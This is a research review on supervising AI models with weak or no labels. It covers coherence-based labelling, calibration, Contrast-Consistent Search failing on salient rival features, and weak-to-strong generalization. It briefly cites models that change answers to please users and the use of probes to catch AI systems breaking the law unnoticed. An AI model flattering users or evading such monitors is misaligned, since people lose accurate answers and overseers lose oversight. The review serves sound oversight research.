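*Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (Mahbub, Pei and Feng, 2026) is the broadest test of ICM across model sizes. (Feng also co-wrote the original ICM paper.) The researchers wanted models to represent the views of particular groups, such as the majority opinion in a given country. They used ICM to label examples of a group's views and put them in the prompt of an instruction-tuned version of the same model. They then compared the improvement with the improvement from correct labels, using two sizes each of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and OLMo 3.

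The effect of size depended on the task. On national opinions, the hardest task for ICM, only Llama 70B did as well with ICM as with correct labels. Most of the others got roughly half to two-thirds of the improvement that correct labels gave. The smallest model, OLMo 3 7B, got worse on three of the four datasets with ICM examples, so there may be a minimum capability below which the method does harm. But on a task about which style of reply a user would prefer, the smaller model in every family gained more than the larger one. Mahbub and colleagues suggest that this task was well within the abilities of even the small models. The larger models may also have had less room to improve.

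Scale doesn't necessarily help with what the pretraining text leaves out. Llama 70B did poorly at predicting opinions in Nigeria. When Mahbub and colleagues gave it four correct labels on questions where it was least certain, its accuracy rose by more than thirty points to 70%. With four labels on randomly chosen questions, accuracy was 42%. A jump that large from so few labels is probably partly due to chance, but it suggests that the model lacked a few facts about Nigerian opinion rather than the ability to use them. A larger model trained on the same text could lack those facts too.

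### Simpler methods do nearly as well

To find out which parts of ICM matter, Shrivastava and colleagues tried techniques that need less compute on the same datasets. The crudest was to put a few randomly labelled examples in the prompt, which shows the model the format of the task but nothing about the right answers. This closed 53–93% of the performance gap between giving the model no examples and giving it many correctly labelled ones. When the task was to judge which reply is more helpful, a single example with a random label came within one percentage point of using correct labels.

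The best results came from combining two parts of ICM, bootstrapping and consistency. Bootstrapping uses the model's predictions from one round as the examples for the next. Consistency keeps the predictions from contradicting each other, for instance by marking only the highest-confidence answer as true when several conflict. With prompting alone, the combination closed 83–100% of the gap, and with fine-tuning it closed 91–99% of the corresponding gap.

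These techniques never calculate mutual predictability, although bootstrapping probably increases it indirectly. They also need much less compute. ICM has to recheck every existing label whenever it considers a new one, so its compute grows with the square of the number of examples. Labelling 256 examples with Llama 70B took hours on four high-end chips, whereas the most compute-intensive bootstrapping run labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

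Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM with the original code and settings. On the helpfulness task, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then fell to 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. They say other researchers had similar problems. But one of the original authors replicated the findings with separate code, and Mahbub and colleagues got the method to work on new datasets by running each search from several random starts and keeping the labels with the highest score. The search may just be unreliable from run to run, which would matter less to a developer who can repeat it many times.

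The simpler methods also change what the earlier results mean. On the blogger task, where ICM scored 80% and people 60%, Wen and colleagues reported that the base model scored about 65% without any examples. Shrivastava and colleagues measured about 75% for the untrained model and 78% with correctly labelled examples. Their scores may be higher partly because they fixed a stray space at the end of the prompt. By their figures, the model was already far better than people at this task, and any elicitation method could add only about three points. The result is still good evidence that a model can know more than its human checkers, but it only weakly supports the claim that ICM brings that knowledge out.

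Matching correct labels was also easier because the training sets were small. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training set from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, accuracy with correct labels rose by roughly ten points. The self-supervised methods mostly didn't improve, and some collapsed to 50–55%. Self-labelling therefore closes a smaller share of the gap as the training set grows. Shrivastava and colleagues think the larger training runs teach the model something new, which elicitation can't do.

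They tested only one model size per task, so their results don't show whether the simple methods improve with size. The results do show that these benchmarks are too easy to distinguish a good elicitation method from a crude one. Canavan and colleagues later built harder tests, and none of the methods did reliably well on them. When Wen and colleagues tried to elicit an arbitrary preference about poems, they did no better than chance.

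### Confidence and correctness

All of these methods treat a label that the model finds probable as more likely to be right. This works best if the model is calibrated, meaning that of the answers to which it gives a probability of 70%, about 70% are correct. A common measure sorts answers into groups by confidence and averages the mismatch:

calibration error = Σₘ (nₘ / N) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

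where nₘ is the number of answers in group m and N is the total. If half the answers have 90% confidence and 80% accuracy, and the other half have 60% for both, the error is 0.05.

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic reported that larger base models were better calibrated on multiple-choice questions. This was encouraging for self-supervised methods because it suggested that a larger model would be better at identifying its own mistakes, but later evidence is more mixed.

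In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers to each open-ended question, grouped the answers that meant the same thing, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Base models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters were well calibrated when they answered directly, and calibration had no visible relationship to size or accuracy.

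Nakkiran and colleagues attribute this calibration to the pretraining objective. If a model were right only 60% of the time when it was 70% confident, it could predict text better just by lowering its confidence in those cases. Even a small model should learn such an easy improvement during pretraining. This explanation applies only if the model knows roughly how it will answer before it starts writing. When base models reasoned step by step on mathematics problems, they became underconfident, because the most common answer was almost always right but often appeared in only a modest share of the samples.

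If small and large base models are equally well calibrated, a label with 95% confidence is wrong one time in twenty whichever model it comes from. The larger model is more useful because it can give more labels at that confidence. But even with good calibration, the wrong labels can all be wrong in similar ways.

Training after pretraining affects calibration much more than model size does. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) measured calibration error on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects.

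| Model | Base model | Instruction-tuned, in chat format |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.245 |

Instruction tuning made every model more accurate but worse calibrated. The larger base model was slightly better calibrated than the smaller one in two model families and worse in the third. After tuning, the larger model was clearly better calibrated than the smaller one in all three families, but still worse than the small base model of the same family.

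The kind of training also affects calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one 7-billion-parameter model. Fine-tuning on example answers, which still rewards accurate probabilities, mostly preserved the model's calibration. Direct preference optimization, which rewards only preferred responses, damaged it. Sharpening probably damages calibration too.

Tuned models also overrate their own answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models the same answer either as their own or as the user's, and asked how likely it was to be correct. Measured by the probability of the word "true", the models' confidence averaged about 16 percentage points higher when the answer was presented as their own. This bias was smaller in the larger model of each family, but when the researchers asked for a percentage instead, the bias was larger in the bigger Qwen3 and Gemma models. If a method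 has a model mark its own answers, this is a reason to present them as someone else's.

### When larger models only look better calibrated

A model can seem better calibrated just because the test has become easier for it. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) found that small models typically stated a confidence between 80% and 100%, regardless of their size or the task. The larger ones had lower calibration error only because their higher accuracy was closer to that range. Similarly, in *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026), Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters stayed close to full confidence after a kind of distillation.

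If that is how the improvement happens, it should disappear when people give the larger model harder work. There is some evidence for this. Michael, BenShushan, Bien and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that commercial models were most overconfident on difficult tests and underconfident on easy ones. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) removed the effect of accuracy by comparing three models only on questions where they all gave the same answer, so each was right 54% of the time. The larger the model, the worse its confidence matched its correctness. The comparison covers only three models, and questions on which they all agree may be unusual, but it is more relevant to supervising stronger models than a fixed test is.

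Other measures suggest slow progress at best. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) tested whether models' confidence stays stable when the wording changes. It found that larger models did slightly better, but the improvement varied a lot with the method of measuring confidence. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) compared how uncertain base models are as they generate text with how well they predict real text. The gap between the two shrank so slowly that reducing it tenfold would take about ten billion times as much data.

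The most practical response for a developer is to take labels from the base model and use the tuned one for conversation. Wen and colleagues used base models for most of their labelling, as did Mahbub and colleagues. *SupportCal* (2026) also uses a base model, but as a reference for correcting the tuned version's confidence without ground-truth labels. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* has some preliminary evidence that the choice between base and tuned models matters more at larger sizes. Its experiments tested whether Qwen3 models scored the answers of highly rated chatbots as more coherent than those of lower-rated ones. Base models improved most with size and chat models least, with reasoning models in between. However, the ratings came from users' preferences, so they are a poor stand-in for truth.

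A base model's confidence is still only as reliable as the text it was trained on. Nakkiran and colleagues say their theory gives no reason to expect good calibration on TruthfulQA, where many people believe the wrong answer. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* measured how much correction models' stated confidence needed, on a scale where 1 means none and higher numbers mean overconfidence. Qwen2.5-7B needed a correction of 0.97 on school science questions and 8.94 on TruthfulQA. Models of every size tested needed a stronger correction on TruthfulQA than on the science questions.

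## Salience: the concept wanted and the concept found

A model can be well calibrated and still answer a different question from the one its developers wanted answered. A search for coherent labels finds labels that fit some concept the model holds, but it doesn't guarantee that this is the concept the developers wanted.

To show this, Wen and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems in which only one poem mentioned the sun, and they counted that poem as the better one. They then told Llama 70B only to judge which poem was better and ran ICM, their search for labels that a model can predict from one another. ICM did no better than guessing at picking the poem that mentioned the sun.

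The model can detect whether a poem contains the word "sun", but it had no reason to associate the sun with quality. It presumably associated quality with other features, and labels based on those could be perfectly coherent. Wen and colleagues conclude that their method can elicit only concepts that are salient to the model, meaning prominent in its internal representation of the data.

The test is a little unfair, since a person given the same instructions would also fail, and a few labelled pairs would probably have revealed the preference. It is more worrying when the instructions name the right concept and the model has it, but the method still finds a different one.

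Another experiment suggests that ICM's labels closely follow the model's own concepts. The researchers compared these labels with correct labels that they had randomly corrupted until both sets were equally accurate. ICM's labels worked much better as examples in a prompt, and the researchers suspect this is because those labels fit the model's understanding of the task. Such a fit helps only when that understanding is right.

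### Contrast-Consistent Search

Researchers first ran into this problem with an older method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS). Burns, Ye and colleagues wanted to find out what a model knows from its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, rather than from what it writes (*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, 2022).

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* completes each yes-or-no question twice, so "Is ibuprofen safe with warfarin?" becomes one text ending in "Yes" and another ending in "No". The model's activations for the two texts differ partly because the last word differs and partly because only one of the texts is true. To remove the first difference, the paper subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from the activation of each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts.

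They then fitted a probe, a simple formula that turns a text's activations into a probability that the text is true. If p⁺ is the probability for the "Yes" text and p⁻ the probability for the "No" text, training minimises the sum of two penalties, averaged over all the questions:

consistency penalty = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))²

confidence penalty = min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The consistency penalty is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe could achieve this by outputting 0.5 every time, so the confidence penalty pushes one of the two probabilities towards zero.

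Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was 71.2% accurate. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on correct labels gave 83.7%. When the researchers began the prompt with wrongly answered questions, one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9% accuracy, while CCS on the same model stayed above 80%. (Correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the model, so the unusual prompt may have been to blame.)

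Burns, Ye and colleagues argued that few features other than truth would satisfy both conditions. They also argued that truth is salient, because even simpler methods could find it. One such method, which just takes the direction in which the differences between paired texts vary most, reached 70.1% accuracy.

### Other features satisfy the same conditions

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can satisfy both conditions perfectly. One example involves four questions and a patient who has some mistaken beliefs.

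| Question | Correct answer | Patient's belief | Mentions warfarin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is ibuprofen safe with warfarin? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Does warfarin raise the risk of bleeding? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Is ibuprofen an antibiotic? | No | No | No |
| Does ibuprofen relieve pain? | Yes | Yes | No |

On the first question, a probe that follows the correct answers gives p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1, so its consistency penalty is (0 − (1 − 1))² = 0. A probe that follows the patient gives p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0, so its penalty is (1 − (1 − 0))² = 0. The smaller probability is 0 in both cases, so the confidence penalty is 0 too. Both penalties are also 0 for a probe that answers "Yes" whenever the question mentions warfarin, and for all 16 ways of answering the four questions.

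A prominent wrong feature can score better than the truth. If a probe follows the truth with some uncertainty and gives 0.15 and 0.9 on the first question, its penalties add up to 0.0025 + 0.0225 = 0.025. The probe that follows the patient's firm mistake has a total penalty of zero.

The proof shows only that such probes exist. Training may not find them, and a simple probe on a real model's activations may not be able to express them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested which features the methods find in practice, mostly with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model.

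In the first experiment, the model read film reviews and the methods had to sort them into positive and negative. Each prompt ended with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. CCS and two simpler methods fell to 50% accuracy on the reviews. The simpler methods mostly sorted the prompts by the added word instead, and so did many runs of CCS.

In the second, they introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and randomly added "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative". The methods then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the tone of the review. A probe trained on correct labels still did well, so the activations contained the right answer, but less prominently.

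In a third experiment, the examples in the prompt showed that Alice disliked capitalism and refused to classify anything as a company, but she gave no opinion on the passage being tested. Almost half of the CCS runs, which differed only in their random starting values, then gave Alice's wrong answer for passages about companies. The simpler methods mostly still gave the correct answer.

These results don't prove that the probes found a representation of Alice's beliefs. As Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge, a probe in the second experiment might only detect whether the word after "Alice thinks it is" matches the word at the end of the prompt, but either way it doesn't detect the truth.

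Wen and colleagues say that ICM addresses this problem by also requiring labels to be predictable from one another. ICM clearly beat CCS, for example by 77% to 67% on judging mathematics solutions. But a wrong concept can also make labels predictable. If every prompt includes Alice's opinion, a model that has seen many labels matching her opinion can easily predict the next one.

### The 2026 stress tests

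Canavan and colleagues tested a wider range of methods on more realistic data. They replaced ICM with bootstrapping, which takes less compute, and also tested easy-to-hard training, which uses correct labels from a much easier task (here, comparing the sizes of two numbers).

One test gave Llama 3.1 8B a school mathematics problem with a correct and an incorrect solution. When the prompt attributed one of the two solutions, chosen at random, to a professor, accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points for most methods. It fell by less than 5 points for most methods when one solution had extra punctuation, and by less than 2 for most when one solution's verb tense was changed.

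Another test used comments from a fact-checking website. When the model was asked whether a comment was left-wing, every method's labels followed political leaning, as they should. But most methods' labels still followed political leaning more closely than accuracy when the model was asked whether the comment was factually correct.

Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion is more salient than punctuation, and political leaning more salient than accuracy. This is plausible, but they inferred salience from which feature the method found. Predicting a failure would take a separate measure of salience, such as how much of the variation in the activations each feature explains.

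Imbalanced training data can also hide the intended concept. Suppose a developer wants to detect malicious commands, but almost all the training examples are safe. The difference between safe and malicious then accounts for very little of the variation in the data, so an unsupervised method is unlikely to find it. The subtraction step in CCS can make this worse. If every claim in the training data is correct, every "Yes" text is true and every "No" text is false, so subtracting each group's average should remove the difference between true and false along with the difference between "Yes" and "No".

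The results only partly fit this explanation. On mathematics solutions, CCS got worse when all the training solutions were correct, as expected, but did as well as usual or better when they were all incorrect. On sequences of computer commands, the researchers measured the chance that a method ranks a random malicious sequence as more suspicious than a random safe one, so random guessing would score 0.5. When at least 99% of the training sequences were safe, no method that trained on them scored above 0.75.

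Salience may also help explain the overconfidence about political opinions that appeared when the researchers mixed them with mathematics problems. CCS scores mainly separated the mathematics from the politics, a prominent difference that has nothing to do with truth.

Two remedies helped somewhat, but neither was reliable across all the tests. One was to combine up to 256 probes, in the hope that some of them would track the truth. Ensembles built from the main directions of variation in the activations were the only methods whose labels matched factual accuracy more closely than political leaning. The other remedy was to add easy labelled examples, either by training a probe on the easy and hard data together or by giving more weight to probes that did well on the easy task. Shrivastava and colleagues caution that easy examples work less well when the hard data are very different from them.

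An earlier fix, from *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), did not appreciably help on the test with the professor. The paper notes that CCS removes the most salient difference between the paired texts, the last word, but that the next most salient difference need not be knowledge. The fix therefore groups similar pairs and subtracts each group's averages separately.

These tests show little about the effect of model size. Canavan and colleagues used only the 8B model for the salience tests and only the 70B model for the questions without factual answers. They compared the two models only on the computer commands, where easy-to-hard training scored 0.67 with the 8B model and 0.87 with the 70B. That is a large improvement, but it comes from one task and a method that uses correct labels.

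### What growth does to salience

Some evidence suggests that truth will become clearer as models grow. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on labelled factual statements and tested them on negated versions of those statements. The probes failed on all six topics with Llama-2-7B. They succeeded on four with Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five with Llama-3.1-70B, and all six with the instruction-tuned 70B model.

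Success only meant beating chance, and the models differed in more than size. The number of successful topics rose from zero with Llama-2-7B to four with the newer Llama-3.1-8B, although the two models are nearly the same size. The probes were also trained on correct labels, so they show that a model represents truth consistently, but not that truth is prominent enough to find without labels.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports that probes trained on one kind of truth, such as scientific facts, usually worked on other kinds, such as logic, but performed close to chance when a model had changed its answer to agree with a user. A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on all of them, so a general truth direction exists, but finding it required labels from every kind.

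Model size made little difference in one comparison of base models. In both an 8B and a 70B Llama, probes trained on other kinds of truth scored 0.74 at detecting answers that the model had changed to please a user. After post-training, the scores fell to 0.59 for the 8B model and 0.62 for the 70B model.

Truth is also harder to find in a model's activations when the task is harder. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, studied models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Their probes were reliable mainly when the model only had to recall a fact, and generalised poorly when checking a statement took several steps, such as counting how many of five cities are in Germany. Probes may do better on larger models, but tasks that are too hard for people to check usually involve many more steps.

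More pessimistically, a larger model may also represent more concepts that a method could find instead of the truth. Predicting what people write requires some idea of what they believe, and where they are mistaken, their beliefs predict their words better than the truth does. Farquhar and colleagues expect powerful models to represent the beliefs of political groups, cultures, famous people and so on. A model may also represent what its evaluators would approve of. Adding consistency rules wouldn't exclude these alternatives, because a sensible person's beliefs also satisfy most such rules.

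Models get better at tracking beliefs as they grow, though not smoothly. Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, used stories in which someone moves an object, sometimes without another character noticing. After the first stage of pretraining, the 7B and 13B Olmo 2 models beat chance at predicting where a character who had missed the move would look, but only when the text used a word like "thinks". The smallest Olmo 2 model did not, nor did any of the Pythia models tested, which had trained on about a tenth as much text.

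The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes similar results about models' internals. Bortoletto and colleagues found in 2024 that representations of characters' beliefs became more reliable with model size and instruction tuning. But these representations shifted with irrelevant changes in wording, while representations of what was actually happening in the story stayed fairly stable. This is mildly encouraging because it suggests that models may represent truth more robustly than characters' beliefs.

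Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, found parts of a 14B model that track whether a representation differs from the current state of the world. These parts respond to outdated photographs as well as false beliefs. The prompt supplied the facts in these experiments, but if larger models also do this for facts about the world, a future method could perhaps use that signal to distinguish the truth from what somebody believes.

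Truth and its rivals could both become more prominent as models get stronger, so the method's success depends on how prominent truth is compared with its strongest rival. Suppose true and false statements lie 2 units apart in a small model's activations, while a professor's two possible opinions lie 3 units apart. In a larger model, the distances might be 4 and 5. Truth has become twice as prominent, but a method that picks out the largest difference would still report the professor's opinion.

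### An experiment that would separate the two possibilities

Researchers could take base models of several sizes, all trained on the same text, and give them questions on which the truth and a rival feature, such as a professor's answers, agree exactly half the time. They would run the unsupervised methods, then use the correct labels only to check which feature each method had followed. If a method's answers match the truth 90% of the time and the professor's answers 50% of the time, the method found the truth. If those figures are reversed, it found the professor's answers. If both figures are 70%, it is probably mixing the two.

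Accuracy alone could mislead here because larger models can answer more questions. The comparison should therefore use only questions that every model can answer when it has correct labels to learn from. This is still imperfect because *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) warns that correct labels don't faithfully reflect a model's knowledge.

The researchers could also vary how strongly the prompt states the rival opinion. Farquhar and colleagues repeated Alice's view up to seven times. One mention was enough to mislead the methods with Chinchilla, but it took several with T5-FLAN-XXL, an instruction-tuned model. If larger models required more repetitions before the labels switched from the truth to Alice's view, that would support the optimistic view. The experiment should also include rivals that nobody inserts, such as common misconceptions, because those are the ones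 developers will meet in practice.

### Failures that nobody notices

An unsupervised method can find the wrong concept and still do well on all its own measurements. The labels may be coherent, the probe's predictions confident and the training penalty close to zero. Agreement between methods isn't much reassurance either. Farquhar and colleagues found that CCS and a simpler method that ignores consistency agreed more often than their accuracies alone would predict, so both can pick up the same wrong feature.

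Developers can test a method on benchmarks with known answers, but the intended concept may be unusually prominent there. Canavan and colleagues give the example of using such a method to detect AI systems breaking the law in ways that people wouldn't notice. Nobody has correct labels for those cases, so developers could fail to notice that the method is inadequate until it fails catastrophically.

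Human spot checks catch some wrong concepts more easily than others. A reviewer would quickly notice labels that follow "Banana" and "Shed", but not labels that follow a mistaken belief the reviewer shares.

A developer can test a method without correct labels by adding an irrelevant feature to the prompts, such as a random word or a stranger's opinion, and seeing whether the method's labels change. If they do, something other than the truth is influencing them. If they don't, the developer has ruled out only that feature. A misconception the model learned from its training text could still determine the labels.

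## The capability gap between supervisor and student

Unsupervised methods can settle on the wrong concept because they have no information about which one the developers intended. A supervisor's labels can point a model towards the right concept even when many of the labels are wrong. But as a model gets further ahead of its supervisor, more of those labels are worse than the model's own judgment, and training on them may limit its performance.

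Burns and colleagues at OpenAI published the founding experiment on this problem in December 2023. Their models are now several generations old, so the exact scores matter less than how the results differed between tasks.

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" fine-tuned base models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which had about ten million times the pretraining compute of the smallest. For the language tasks, it converted 22 existing datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment into yes-or-no questions. For the chess puzzles, a model read the moves so far and had to find the best next move. For reward modelling, the model read two replies to a user and had to predict which a person had preferred, using comparisons from the data behind ChatGPT.

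### Different trends on different tasks

Students beat their supervisors in nearly every pairing, even when trained only on the flawed labels. The share of the distance to the strong ceiling that they recovered (the PGR) depended on the task.

| Task | Typical PGR | Larger student, same supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | Above 20% at the widest gaps, often above 50% for the largest students | PGR rose |
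| Chess puzzles | Sometimes above 40% at small gaps, near zero with the smallest supervisors | PGR fell |
| Reward modelling | About 10%, almost never above 20% | PGR stayed low |

The result for reward modelling is the most worrying, because that task is the closest to alignment. A reward model that recovers a tenth of the gap would pass most of its supervisor's limitations on to the assistant. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models.

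"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" leaves open why the language tasks went so much better than predicting the preferences of ChatGPT's raters. Part of the reason may be that the knowledge needed for the language tasks was more salient in the base models. On many of those tasks, the largest models did about as well with five correct examples in a prompt as they did after fine-tuning, so the relevant knowledge was easy to draw out. The raters' preferences were probably less salient.

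One of their remedies fits this explanation. Before training the student on weak labels, they trained it to predict the text of the replies, without telling it which ones people had preferred. This raised the PGR by roughly 10–20 points. When they also stopped training at the best moment, the PGR reached 30–40%, but they needed correct labels to find that moment. Some of the replies may also have come from people or stronger models, so the student could have learned from the text what a good reply looks like.

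In a small test with images, the students' accuracy rose as the gap widened, but the PGR fell. The supervisor, an early image classifier called AlexNet, was right 56.6% of the time. One student reached 60.7% under a ceiling of 63.7%, for a PGR of 58%. A stronger student reached 64.2% under a ceiling of 74.9%, for a PGR of 42%.

### Learning the supervisor's mistakes

A model normally overfits by memorising examples it sees many times. In the reward-modelling experiments, when the gap was wide, a student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell well before the student had seen every example once. It had not seen any example twice, so it was presumably overfitting to the pattern of its supervisor's mistakes. When the gap was small, accuracy usually kept rising.

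Stopping training at the best moment would have raised the PGR by about 5 points on reward modelling and 15 on the language tasks. A developer without correct labels can stop when the student best predicts held-out weak labels, but on the language tasks this gave only about a third of the improvement.

Burns and colleagues also measured how often student and supervisor gave the same answer. If a supervisor is right on 70% of questions, a perfect student would agree with it on 70%. A student that agrees on 85% must repeat at least half of its supervisor's mistakes. In the experiments, agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, so students were copying some mistakes on every kind of task.

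Larger students copied fewer of their supervisor's errors, which is surprising because a larger model has more capacity to fit whatever labels it gets. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller ones, at least with limited data. This is compatible with the overfitting seen when the capability gap is wide. A student far more capable than its supervisor has more accuracy to lose, so even if its accuracy falls during training, it can still end up copying fewer errors than a smaller student.

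How far this is good news depends on how easy the mistakes are to learn. In one test, Burns and colleagues built supervisors that used only some of the features available to the student, so the student could reproduce their answers exactly. It barely improved on them. When they instead flipped correct labels at random until the labels were just as inaccurate, the student did much better than its labels. They also tried putting all the wrong labels on the longest questions, and students picked up that pattern much faster than the mistakes of a real weak model. (People's mistakes may be easy to learn too, since models read so much of what people write.)

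A student that repeats its supervisor's mistakes may still represent the right answers internally. On a subset of the language tasks, a probe trained on correct labels predicted the answer from the base model's activations with 72% accuracy. After the model had trained on weak labels, the same kind of probe reached 78%. That was clearly better than the student's own answers and not far below the 82% from full training on correct labels. Training on weak labels therefore seems to have made the right concept more prominent in the model, though the student's answers still followed its supervisor too closely.

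### Trusting the student more than its labels

The most successful remedy on the language tasks was an auxiliary confidence loss, which rewards the student for sticking to its own answers when they conflict with the label. For each question, the student learns to match a mixture of the two:

target = (1 − α) · supervisor's label + α · student's own verdict

The supervisor's label is a probability. The student's verdict is 1 if its probability for "yes" is above a threshold and 0 if below. The threshold is set for each batch so that exactly half of the questions count as "yes". The weight α rises from 0 over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

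Suppose a weak supervisor assigns a probability of 0.8 to the claim that ibuprofen is safe to take with warfarin, and the student assigns it 0.3. With a threshold of 0.5, the student's verdict is 0, meaning false.

| α | Target | Effect on the student's 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | Pulls it towards the supervisor's mistake |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | Pulls it up slightly, but the answer stays "no" |
| 0.75 | 0.2 | Makes it more confident that the claim is false |

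The self-supervised part of the method is the student's own contribution to its training target. For the largest student, that contribution reaches three quarters of the target by the end of the warm-up. The supervisor's labels have the most influence early on, when they probably serve mainly to show the student which task to do.

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. Students copied far fewer of the supervisor's mistakes, while their agreement with its correct answers changed less. They also overfit less. At wide gaps, stopping at the ideal moment instead of relying on weak labels now added only about 5 points of PGR. By contrast, keeping only the labels the supervisor was most confident in helped when the labels were about 60% accurate but stopped helping at around 70–80%.

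The evidence that the confidence loss helps is weaker for smaller models. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, repeated the experiment with a supervisor of 0.5 billion parameters and a student of 8 billion. The student beat its supervisor on all 21 datasets that had room for improvement. Adding the confidence loss improved results on 16 of the 21, which is not enough to rule out chance (p = 0.135 and 0.079 on two statistical tests). EleutherAI points out that the loss also made little difference to the GPT-4 family at roughly these sizes. The two sets of results agree, but the evidence for a large improvement still comes from OpenAI's own models.

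### When trusting the student backfires

The confidence loss works the same way whether or not the student is right. If the supervisor had given the ibuprofen claim a probability of 0.2 and the student 0.6, the target with α = 0.75 would be 0.8, and training would strengthen the student's mistake.

When a student and its supervisor disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right, so the student is right in most disagreements only if it is more accurate overall. A student with 90% accuracy and a supervisor with 60% might disagree on 38 questions out of 100, with the student right on 34. If their accuracies are 72% and 70% and they disagree on 20, the student is right on only 11. Trusting the student in those disagreements reinforces nearly as many errors as correct answers. This may be why the loss did slightly worse than ordinary training for smaller students and helped little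 when the gap was small. It also helped little or did some harm on datasets where larger models are less accurate even when trained on correct labels.

Even a much more accurate student may hold a misconception about painkillers, and the confidence loss will strengthen it while average accuracy rises.

Unbalanced data cause a different problem. If only one command in a batch of 32 is malicious but half the batch has to count as malicious, 15 safe commands get the wrong label. Burns and colleagues balanced their datasets, and they found that confidence losses worked badly on highly unbalanced data without this kind of adjustment. They suggest estimating the right proportion from the supervisor's labels, which works only if the supervisor gets the proportion about right. The adjustment is also practical only for tasks with a few possible answers, so it wouldn't easily extend to free-form advice.

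The clearest failure came when Burns and colleagues made the supervisor easy to imitate. They ended every question with the supervisor's opinion of the answer, such as "I think this is correct", and then prompted the student for its own judgment. Average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary training, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss. The student's judgment was probably no longer independent of the supervisor's, so giving it more weight mostly meant counting the supervisor's judgment twice. The tests with Alice's opinion failed in much the same way.

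EleutherAI relied even more on the student by having it relabel its own training data after training, then training a fresh copy of the model on the new labels. Two rounds brought no consistent improvement. EleutherAI expects that after many rounds the student might converge on whatever is most salient to it, even if that is unrelated to the original task.

### Weak teachers for reasoning models

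The original experiments mostly used short answers. Reasoning models write out long solutions before they answer, so a weak teacher can supply every step as well as the final answer. In *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025) took small models already trained in earlier work to reason with reinforcement learning, and trained larger models to imitate their solutions. The scores below are for one 7-billion-parameter student on a standard set of mathematics problems.

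| Training | Accuracy | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.2% | – |
| Imitating a 0.5B teacher (32.2% accurate) | 52.0% | 41% |
| Imitating a 1.5B teacher (59.0% accurate) | 71.2% | 58% |
| Reinforcement learning with correct answers | 80.2% | 100% |

The student with the smaller teacher recovered 41% of the gap and still ended up 8 points worse than before training. Both can be true because the measure, like PGR, starts from the teacher's accuracy and doesn't account for what the student could already do. Burns and colleagues saw this on chess, where some students with very weak supervisors did worse than the same model with no fine-tuning. A positive PGR therefore doesn't show that weak supervision helped the student.

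Yuan and colleagues also report recovering 94% of the gap with the 1.5B teacher when they kept only the solutions that reached the correct final answer. This filter is reasonable in mathematics, but it adds an external check that would not exist for problems nobody can solve.

A later method avoids much of the damage by having the student write the solutions. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*, had a weaker teacher score each word of the student's own work:

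reward for a word = log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

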